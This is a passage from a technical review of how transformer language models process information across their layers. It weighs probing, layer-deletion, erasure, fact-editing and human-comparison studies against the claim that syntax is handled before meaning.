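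The contrast between lemmas and inflection partly reflects the two tasks. There are thousands of lemmas and only a handful of inflection categories, so the lemma score has further to fall. The lemma probes also had almost no selectivity, meaning that they did about as well when each word had a random label. This is expected, because predicting a lemma is largely memorising which word goes with which label. The lemma curve therefore measures little beyond how easily a linear probe can tell words apart at each depth.

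### Syntax and meaning in a much larger model

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested "syntax, then meaning" more directly in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and for their main results they compared the geometry of its hidden states instead of training a probe.

They started with about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words. Each had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Each also had a paraphrase, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules". To get one vector per sentence, they either joined the vectors of its last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order, or averaged them, which obscures it.

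They then asked, at each layer, whether the original sentences were arranged in the same way as their partners. Take one original sentence and find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. Now look at the partners of those two sentences and record how close a neighbour one is to the other, with rank 1 for the closest. Do this for every sentence, repeat it in the other direction, and with N sentences there are 2N ranks:

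similarity = 1 − (sum of the ranks) / N²

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the ranks for 2,000 sentences average about 1,000. Their sum is then 4,000 × 1,000, or N², and the similarity is 0. If every rank is 1, the similarity is almost exactly 1. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

At every layer, the similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 with joined vectors and above 0.4 with averaged ones. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it didn't clearly drop until the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

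Acevedo and colleagues say that this partially confirms the pipeline. It confirms that meaning becomes prominent later than syntax, but it does not confirm a syntactic stage, because the match between syntax twins is already high in the lowest layers and stays roughly constant. Paraphrases match best in the central layers, which Jawahar and colleagues assigned to syntax, so the location of meaning also differs from the BERT slogan.

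The result also fits poorly with the stripes hypothesis of Niu and colleagues, in which semantic information is spread the most evenly. In DeepSeek-V3, syntactic information is spread evenly and semantic information is concentrated.

The early syntax score calls for caution because the twins share a sequence of parts of speech, and most parts of speech can be guessed from the word alone. Joined vectors keep the words in order, so much of the match could exist before any layer has combined one word with another. Paraphrases differ in wording and structure by design, so they need more processing before they match. The two curves may differ partly because the syntax test is easier to pass with the initial word vectors.

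### Removing syntax and removing meaning

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that the meanings would roughly cancel out and leave a "syntactic centroid". For a "semantic centroid" they averaged translations of the sentence into six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. They then removed from the sentence's vector X whatever lay in the direction of the centroid S:

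X − (X·S / |S|²) S

If X is (3, 4) and the centroid points along the first axis, the result is (0, 4).

Removing the semantic centroid barely affected the match between syntax twins, and removing an unrelated sentence's semantic centroid had about the same effect. Removing the syntactic centroid reduced the match between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues infer that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning, and note that this is compatible with some linguists' view that syntax is an autonomous module.

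Their other test gave a different result on that asymmetry. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and separately measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table shows the best score at any layer, in per cent.

| What they removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
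| Semantic centroid | 85 | 66 |
| Syntactic centroid | 10 | 90 |

In the second test, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly *easier* to find. Both tests support the view that syntax and meaning are partly separate, but only the first supports the claim that meaning depends on syntax more than the reverse.

In the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors, so most of the squared length comes from other components. Acevedo and colleagues also did not test the removals while the model was generating text. Of the four readings of a layer claim, their results address what is decodable but do not establish what the model uses.

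### Small phrases before whole clauses

A pipeline might also exist within syntax. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network builds small phrases first and then connects them, or builds the main structure first and then fills in the details. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the small phrases are "the film", "positive reviews" and "from critics". The main structure links "received" to "film", "reviews" and "from".

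At each depth, they trained a tree-recovering probe like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, on a weighted mixture of all layers up to that depth. They then calculated one expected layer for the links within phrases and another for the main verb's links. They used 50,000 one-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 5,000 of them for testing.

Someya and colleagues found that the main structure had the highest expected layer in both sizes of BERT and in all four types of sentence they examined. They describe this as bottom-up construction. The result appeals to supporters of the pipeline because it concerns a single kind of information and so avoids arguments about which tasks count as semantic.

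The distance between words is another possible explanation. Links within a phrase usually join close neighbours, while a verb's links tend to join words that are further apart, and the comparison does not hold distance constant. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) show how much distance can matter in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained probes of the same family at layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences designed to vary one difficulty at a time.

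The probes were more likely to treat two words as linked the closer together they were. In simple sentences with added adverbs, like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Deep nesting also caused errors. At ten levels down in the parse tree, the trained probe did no better than the plain distances between hidden states.

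In the same tests, a word's predictability made little difference to how well the probes did, which ruled out the possibility that they merely picked up which words tend to occur together. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the probes recovered far more links overall than simple baselines did. These probes do detect syntax, but they detect short and shallow links much more easily than long and deep ones, and this can bias a layer-by-layer comparison.

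Someya and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggest that distance is not the full explanation. On the same kinds of sentences, with the same distances, the expected layers for the small and main structures were close together in both sizes of GPT-2 they tested, so the two kinds of structure seem to develop in parallel. One possible reason is that GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for "film" can't contain anything about "received". Whatever the reason, the bottom-up construction found in BERT doesn't extend even to GPT-2, another small transformer of the same period.

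Someya and colleagues also tested whether timing affects performance. They gave BERT pairs like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The main structure tended to appear early when the smaller BERT got a pair wrong, and late when the larger one did. They infer that the best time to connect the subject with the verb is somewhere in between.

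That inference is based on only 16 errors by the smaller model and 17 by the larger one, out of 1,000 pairs. The published error bars cover five training runs of the probe, but they don't measure how much the result would change with a different set of failures. Because the effects go in opposite directions in two versions of the same model, chance explains them at least as well as an optimal time does.

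### Information that the model fails to use

Even where a probe reliably finds some piece of syntax, the model may use it at a different depth or not at all. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this with sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The person meant to leave is Mary in the first sentence and John in the second, so choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer only after "told".

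They wrote 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. For each of seven models, they recorded which noun the model preferred when it answered a question or chose a paraphrase, applied the logit lens at every layer, and trained linear probes to pick out the right noun. The table gives accuracies in per cent; guessing would score 50.

| Model | Model's own choices | Logit lens, best layer | Probe, best result |
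|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The gap is widest for the "promised" sentences. On these, the small instruction-tuned Qwen model (trained further to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant) answered only 25% of the questions correctly, although a probe recovered the right noun 90.3% of the time. The gap persisted in the larger Qwen3 14B, which chose the right paraphrase for 95.8% of the "told" sentences but only 58.3% of the "promised" ones, while its best probe made no errors on either.

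Some of this ordering is built into the scoring. The figure for the model's own choices is an average over two formats, whereas the probe's figure is the best result from any layer and any of five combinations of tokens, a selection method that Lu and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Qwen3 0.6B has 28 layers and therefore 140 probes. On 48 two-way questions, the best of 140 independent guessers would score nearly 70%. Real probes overlap, so luck would help them less. The probe scores for Gemma and the instruction-tuned Llama could still be mostly luck, but those for Qwen are too high for that.

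A model's apparent failure to use information may also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt set no task, the instruction-tuned Llama chose the right noun 71.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% in the main test.

The result most relevant to layer depth comes from copying hidden states between runs. In the instruction-tuned models, the answer became readable with the logit lens about ten layers later than with a probe, a gap that would be more than a third of the depth of Qwen3 0.6B. Lu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A late logit-lens reading also doesn't necessarily mean that the model computed the answer late, because the lens can miss information in the middle layers. Still, the question of which layer of such a model handles "promised" has two reasonable answers that are many layers apart.

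### What carries over from BERT

The pipeline's account of surface features applies best to later models. In all 25 models that Li and Subramani studied, linear probes recover word identity less accurately as depth increases, even though the models differ greatly in size, training and language.

The claim that meaning becomes available later than syntax has less support, but supporters of the pipeline can fairly count the DeepSeek-V3 result as a successful prediction. The model matches sentences with the same syntactic structure from the first layers but matches paraphrases only in later layers, even though it is about 2,000 times the size of the larger BERT and learned mainly by predicting the next token.

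Probing of later models has not reproduced the division into stages. Most studies find syntax strongest in the middle layers, but the comparison of syntax twins finds it at every depth, and inflection shows no peak when the probe reads the inflected word. Small phrases come before the main clause in BERT but not in GPT-2. These results need not conflict, since they concern different properties, tokens and models. But a claim such as "syntax is in the middle layers" does not specify the property, token or model, and the evidence from later models suggests that its truth depends on all three.

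## Removing, swapping and editing layers

The crudest way to find out whether a network uses a layer is to remove it, which the residual stream makes easy. Removing layer 8 means leaving its contribution out of the sum, so layer 9 receives x<sub>7</sub> instead of x<sub>7</sub> + f<sub>8</sub>. In a strict pipeline, this would do serious damage because each stage depends on the previous stage's output.

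### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from eight language models with 12 to 48 layers. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 9, for example, ran before layer 8. Without retraining the models, they measured how often an altered model's top prediction matched the original's on a million tokens of text.

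Deleting one middle layer or swapping two left the models with 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some operations can run in either order. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in the Pythia models but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust partly because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, so redundancy may depend on training as well as design.

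Of the four readings of a layer claim, deletion tests the one about use, which is whether the rest of the network uses the layer's contribution. It does not show what that contribution contains. To support "layer 8 does agreement", one would have to show that deleting layer 8 harms agreement more than other abilities. An average over a million tokens could easily hide this difference. If one prediction in fifty depends on a difficult case of agreement, deleting a layer that is essential only for those cases would change just 2% of the predictions.

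A small effect also doesn't prove that a layer is idle, since later layers sometimes compensate for missing work.

### Four stages without a human counterpart

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements of attention, the logit lens and counts of certain neurons (single units in the second part of a layer). They proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Position | Proposed work | Main evidence |
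|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joins word fragments, and the parts of names, into units | attention favours the previous five tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | builds up information from the context | probe scores rise, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turns that information into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way up |
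| Residual sharpening | last few layers | clears away unneeded features and adjusts confidence | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The network's task, rather than human psychology, explains these stages. Detokenization is necessary because the software that prepares the text breaks words into fragments, and sharpening is necessary because the model must assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

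The stages are still tentative. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that particular kinds of token may go through the stages differently. Deleting layers mainly distinguishes the ends of the network from the middle. Deleting a layer on either side of the boundary between the second and third stages does similarly little harm, so the evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts.

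Lad and colleagues also repeat part of the pipeline claim when they describe the second stage's features as progressing from shallow syntax to richer meaning. They took this description from earlier research and did not test it, so it does not independently support the claim.

### Reordering the middle of the network

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT. They left some layers at each end unchanged and altered all the layers in between at once. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful, judged by overall scores on standard language tests.

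| Change to the middle layers | What the network then does |
|---|---|
| Repeat | runs copies of the centre layer in place of all of them |
| Skip | leaves them all out |
| Parallel | gives them all the same input and averages their outputs |
| Reverse | runs them from last to first |
| Random order | runs them in a shuffled order |
| Looped parallel | repeats the parallel step three times |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer is worse than removing them, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same thing. Sun and colleagues found that the copies push the hidden states away from a form the remaining layers can use. Reversing the middle layers works better than skipping them, so a layer can still contribute something useful when its input comes from a different layer than usual. Running them in random order works better still, perhaps because it keeps half of all pairs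 of layers in their original order on average, while reversal keeps none.

This matters for the pipeline claim because the experiment includes BERT. If BERT's middle layers had to process syntax before meaning, reversing their order should ruin its performance. Instead, performance declined gradually as Sun and colleagues reversed more layers. This is good evidence against a strict pipeline, but weaker evidence against a loose one. The standard tests for BERT include further training on each task, so the model could have adapted to the new order. The overall score also averages across tasks, including judging grammar and comparing the meanings of two sentences, so it can't show whether the new order harmed one more than the other.

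Layer order matters most for mathematics. With some of its middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 set up one word problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues infer that reasoning depends more on layer order than everyday language does.

That is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference because a single wrong step makes a long calculation wrong. If the altered model has a 98% chance of getting each of 50 tokens right, it gets the whole answer right only 36% of the time.

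### Whether later layers build on earlier results

If a model can do without many of its layers, it is unclear what the extra ones are for. They might let the model combine intermediate results into more complex ones, or they might spread the same work over smaller steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tests these two explanations, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B.

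They ran the model on a maths problem and recorded what every layer added to the residual stream. Then they ran it again without layer s and measured how much the contribution of each later layer ℓ had changed:

effect of s on ℓ = ‖f<sub>ℓ</sub> − f′<sub>ℓ</sub>‖ / ‖f<sub>ℓ</sub>‖

Here f<sub>ℓ</sub> is layer ℓ's normal contribution and f′<sub>ℓ</sub> is its contribution when layer s is missing. The effect is 0 if the two contributions are the same.

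Layers in the first half affected the layers above them much more strongly than layers in the second half did. The late layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce, but skipping them only at earlier tokens made almost no difference to later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that the model uses again.

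They then asked whether harder problems use more layers. A model that finds the capital of the country where the Louvre stands should first find France and then, in a later layer, Paris. They took e<sub>ℓ</sub>, the average effect of skipping layer ℓ on later layers at later tokens, and calculated a depth score:

depth score = (1·e<sub>1</sub> + 2·e<sub>2</sub> + … + L·e<sub>L</sub>) / (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>L</sub>)

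The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. But the score is the same kind of average as the expected layer, so it can hide the same differences. If an easy problem used layers 15 to 25 evenly and a hard one used layers 1 to 39 evenly, both would score 20.

Csordás and colleagues tested individual problems instead of averaging over many. They replaced one token's hidden state at a chosen layer with an uninformative one, to find the layer up to which the model's output depended on that token. In arithmetic, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the network. The numbers for later steps did not stay important for more layers than the others, although they should have if the model had worked through the steps in successive layers.

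Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model mostly performs the same kind of computation in smaller steps. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar stretching effect in the two sizes of BERT.

This may not be true of every transformer. The small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

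The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size makes less relative difference in later layers. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) argues that a layer's computation can be informative even when much of its output is redundant. The second half of a network may therefore be more useful than its small contributions suggest.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, looking for the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. This point stayed at roughly the same relative depth across model sizes, in models with extra training in long written reasoning, and on tasks from common sense to competition mathematics.

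The position of this change depends heavily on how it is measured. In one 64-layer model, on the common-sense task, the change came at layer 43 when judged by the direction of each layer's contribution, but at layers 60 and 61 when judged by two measures based on the logit lens. The share of the network that only refines the prediction is therefore a third by the first measure and close to zero by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

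*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply. It controlled difficulty more tightly by using short family stories with single-word answers and varying the number of relations to combine from 2 to 10. A story might mention a man's son and then the son's sister, and the model has to work out that she is the man's daughter.

In some of the larger models, the correct answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly at every length. Curth and colleagues then copied hidden states between runs on slightly different stories to trace the layers at which information about a relation reached other tokens. In longer stories, it usually began to spread in earlier layers. So the models did use more layers for harder problems,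 partly by starting earlier. A score built to detect a shift towards later layers could miss this.

The effect was clearer after training on the task. When training could change all their weights, GPT-2 and Pythia models reached answers to harder stories at later layers. But they lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained with only limited changes to their attention kept that ability and handled the longer stories, but the logit lens showed little sign of adaptation in them. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model may have few layers to spare for harder reasoning because it needs them for other work, such as detokenization.

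Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, are more sceptical that layers build on each other. They contrast three ways a network could use its depth. Layers could build increasingly abstract representations, as in going from syntax to meaning to reasoning. They could follow a smooth path in ever smaller steps. Or they could act like an ensemble, each making a similar estimate with a different error, so the errors partly cancel.

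In a small Pythia model, the middle layers changed the hidden states of 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. If layers built up abstractions, simple tokens should have stopped changing early, but almost none did except the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against hidden states following a smooth path through the layers.

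If a network's layers average independent estimates, the squared error should be proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 models and found that the part of the prediction error due to limited depth falls as 1/L<sup>1.2</sup>. The uncertainty in the exponent is 0.3, so the data are compatible with 1/L.

This may still be compatible with the damage Sun and colleagues caused by repeating one layer, because identical estimates all have the same error and so their errors can't cancel. The evidence that the layers are similar is still indirect, since two layers can change a hidden state by the same amount and do quite different things. The first and last layers don't fit the ensemble picture, because they change the hidden states far more than the other layers do.

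### How depth limits sequential steps

A fixed number of layers also mathematically limits what a network can compute in a single pass. For example, a long list of instructions such as "exchange the first and third cups" might rearrange five cups. Following the instructions one at a time takes one step per instruction. But neighbouring instructions can be combined in pairs, all in the same round, and the resulting rearrangements can be paired again until only one remains. Eight instructions take three rounds, and n instructions take about log<sub>2</sub> n.

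In 2022 William Merrill and colleagues proved that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit of constant depth can. If a widely held conjecture about such circuits is correct, no such transformer can solve cup problems of every length. Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough.

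This helps reconcile the theory with the weak effects in experiments. Family relations can also be combined in pairs, so a story with 2 relations needs one round and a story with 10 needs four. In a network with dozens of layers, three more rounds might hardly change a depth score. Chains of factual questions are harder to shorten this way, because the model has to identify the country before it can look up the capital.

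The limit applies to one pass through the network. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can use them as input, and each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. The theorems also set only a minimum depth for a problem. They do not determine which layer performs which step, so they do not support assigning syntax or meaning to particular layers.

### Erasing a property

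Deleting a whole layer removes everything it contributes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to remove only one property, such as part of speech. The experimenter trains a linear probe to predict the property, then removes from the hidden states the directions the probe relies on. The experimenter repeats this with new probes trained on what remains, until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label. The altered states then go through the rest of the network. If its predictions get much worse, the network was probably using the property.

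Removing any directions does some damage, so each erasure should be compared with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how often the 12-layer BERT predicted the right word after erasure at its final layer. In this test, BERT could see the word and only had to reproduce it, which it normally did 94% of the time. The last two columns come from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), which repeated the experiment with a gentler method that removes one direction for each label.

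| Erased property | Probe accuracy | After original erasure | After random removal | After gentler erasure | After matching random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | – | – |
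| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | – | – |

Probes found phrase boundaries quite well, yet erasing the boundary information did no harm. The information was decodable at a layer, but the rest of the network did not need it for this task. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to the harm from erasure, with a rank correlation of about 0.09, but with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant.

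The original method exaggerated the harm. To erase grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, so little other information could remain. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties they tested. With the gentler method, erasure did less damage than before but always more than random removal. So BERT does seem to use syntactic information to predict words, though the effect is much smaller than originally reported.

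Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each layer separately. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, erasing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Erasing named entities did the most harm at layer 4, and erasing phrase boundaries did the most at layers 5 to 7. The early peak for part of speech fits the pipeline claim, but the claim puts phrases before entities, which is the opposite of the order found here.

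When the word was left unmasked in BERT's input, erasing part of speech or named entities did the most harm at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues interpret such results as showing which layers are responsible for processing a property. But layer 11 may be sensitive simply because only one later layer remains to recover the erased information. When part of speech was erased in the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of the information, and a probe lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 after erasure in the upper half.

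The layer results also come from the original erasure method, so they need repeating with a gentler one.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also tried to find the layers that store individual facts, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Causal tracing starts with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". One model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers at one token and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

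share restored = (p<sub>restored</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>) / (p<sub>original</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>)

If restoring layers 4 to 8 brings back most of the probability, those layers carry the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that carry a fact are also the ones to edit to change it, for example to make the model say "Rome" instead. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer.

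Knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing result at that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

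ROME's average score was over 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, where success varied more, and tracing still never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

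Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at layer 6 can override information that the model normally adds at layer 16, because both layers write to the same residual stream. They found this surprising because they expected later layers to depend strongly on receiving the right input from earlier ones. The layer swaps published the following year make it less surprising.

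Tracing and editing both test what affects the output, but tracing finds states that carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing finds weights that can change it. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

Two of the 2022 critics applied a similar argument to syntax in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper re-examined the claim that a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the upper layers store each fact. They applied the method used to find those neurons to phrases such as "this student" and "these students", and found one BERT neuron associated with singular determiners and another with plural ones. Switching off the plural neuron made words like "these" and "several" less likely, but reversed BERT's choice between "these" and "this" in at most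 5.2% of test sentences. It also affected "scattered", which often accompanies plural nouns but doesn't require them. The neuron therefore seems to reflect both a rule of grammar and which words tend to occur together.

The neurons for agreement and the neurons for facts were in the same top layers. Niu and colleagues go too far in treating this as a refutation of the view that syntax is processed in lower layers than meaning, because the search looks for neurons with a large effect on the probability of the output word. Lad and colleagues found that neurons promoting particular words are concentrated in the second half of a network, so this kind of search will tend to find late neurons whatever the subject. BERT could detect in its middle layers that a noun is plural and still use a neuron near the top to choose "these".

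The 2024 paper has a better argument against assigning knowledge to layers. The neuron search and causal tracing both measure effects on the output, yet the first places facts near the top of the network and the second places them in the middle.

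## Comparing layer depth with human processing

The experiments on deleting, swapping and editing layers had no human participants, so they cannot show whether a layer works like a stage of human processing. Researchers have since compared layers with reading times, mouse movements and brain recordings, and their results are the best support for interpreting layer depth in cognitive terms.

### A tempting wrong answer

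Someone trying to name the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same pattern across the layers of 20 models. Eighteen were language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two were vision models. The models worked on six kinds of task:

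| Task | Example of a tempting error | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Chicago for Springfield | 56 people typed answers |
| Recognising capitals | the same | 41 people chose between two cities |
| Classifying animals | a whale as a fish | mouse movements of 108 people |
| Gender | "man" for a carpenter who is a grandmother | none |
| Syllogisms | rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable | accuracy and response times |
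| Recognising distorted images | none defined | accuracy and response times |

At each layer ℓ, they used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers:

log-odds at layer ℓ = log p<sub>ℓ</sub>(right answer) − log p<sub>ℓ</sub>(wrong answer)

The log-odds are positive when the right answer is more probable than the wrong one. At −2, the wrong answer is about seven times as probable.

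Their "change of mind" measure is the distance the log-odds recover from their lowest point, ignoring any rise above zero:

change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − lowest log-odds

If the log-odds never fall below zero, the score is 0. "Time to decision" is the first layer from which the log-odds stay at or above zero until the end, or the last layer if there is no such layer.

Suppose a network has five layers, with log-odds of −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest value is −2 and the final value is positive, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. The log-odds become positive at layer 4 and stay positive, so the time to decision is 4.

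The printed formula for time to decision, which is still in the revised version of the paper, takes the largest layer that meets the condition instead of the smallest. It would give every item the last layer, which is 5 in the example. But the published scores vary, so the formula is probably a misprint.

The name "change of mind" is also a little misleading. If the final log-odds in the example were −0.5, the score would still be 1.5, even though the model would answer "Chicago".

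Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, as the comparison with people predicts. The exceptions were the change-of-mind scores on the gender and syllogism tasks.

Model size mattered too. On questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-2 on average favoured the wrong city at every layer, and the largest Llama model favoured the right one throughout. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 switched from the wrong city to the right one across its layers. But mid-sized models had higher change-of-mind scores even for items without a tempting answer, so part of the effect may come from how late answers emerge in these models in general.

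### Predicting what people do

Hu and colleagues then tested whether processing across a model's layers helps to predict human accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. They first fitted a regression using only final-layer measures, such as the probability of the right answer, and then added one measure of processing across the layers. This is a better test than a simple correlation, because a question that leaves the model uncertain at the final layer is likely to be hard for people too.

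Many of these additions improved the prediction, including in the vision task, and many still did when the baseline came from a middle layer. Larger models predicted human behaviour better on the tasks of recognising capitals and judging syllogisms, but worse on classifying animals.

The statistics probably overstate the improvement because, for the capitals and animals, the regressions allow for differences between people but not between items. If 50 people answer the question about Illinois, the analysis treats their answers as 50 separate tests of a model measure that has only one value for Illinois. With only 42 capitals and 19 animals, a few unusual items could make a measure look useful.

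Even without this problem, the result would show only that people and models have difficulty with some of the same items. Hu and colleagues say they do not try to match particular layers to particular moments in human processing.

### Fast and slow measures of reading

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) compares particular layers with particular human measures. It uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding words. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Researchers usually calculate surprisal from a model's last layer, but this study calculated it from every layer of 21 models and measured how much each layer's surprisal improved predictions of human data.

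Some of these measures record fast responses. First-pass gaze duration is how long a reader's eyes spend on a word before moving on, and self-paced reading time is how long a reader takes to press a button to see the next word. Others are thought to capture fuller processing. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is often linked to its meaning.

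The table gives the average improvement in fit across models for the first, middle and last fifths of the layers. Improvement is measured in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per word, and figures are comparable only within a row. The results come from the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

| Texts | Human measure | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
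|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| UCL sentences | first-pass gaze | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| UCL sentences | N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| UCL sentences | second-pass gaze | 68.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| UCL sentences | P600 | 17.7 | 1.8 | 11.4 |

The first two rows cover the same stories, but the early layers best predict people's reading times and the late layers best predict their Maze times.

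The last two rows do not fit the pattern. Second-pass gaze is the time readers spend on a word when they return to it, and the P600 is a brain response that appears 500 to 700 milliseconds after a word. Both come late, but the early layers predict them best. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm the pattern beyond the four established measures.

The layers that best predict human data also vary with the lens, the dataset and the model. With the ordinary logit lens, the first fifth of the layers best predicts the UCL N400 data. With the tuned lens, the last fifth best predicts all three behavioural measures, including first-pass gaze, on a further set of sentences. In a test of 13 languages with multilingual models, the best layers for gaze duration are usually later than in the main experiment, even for English.

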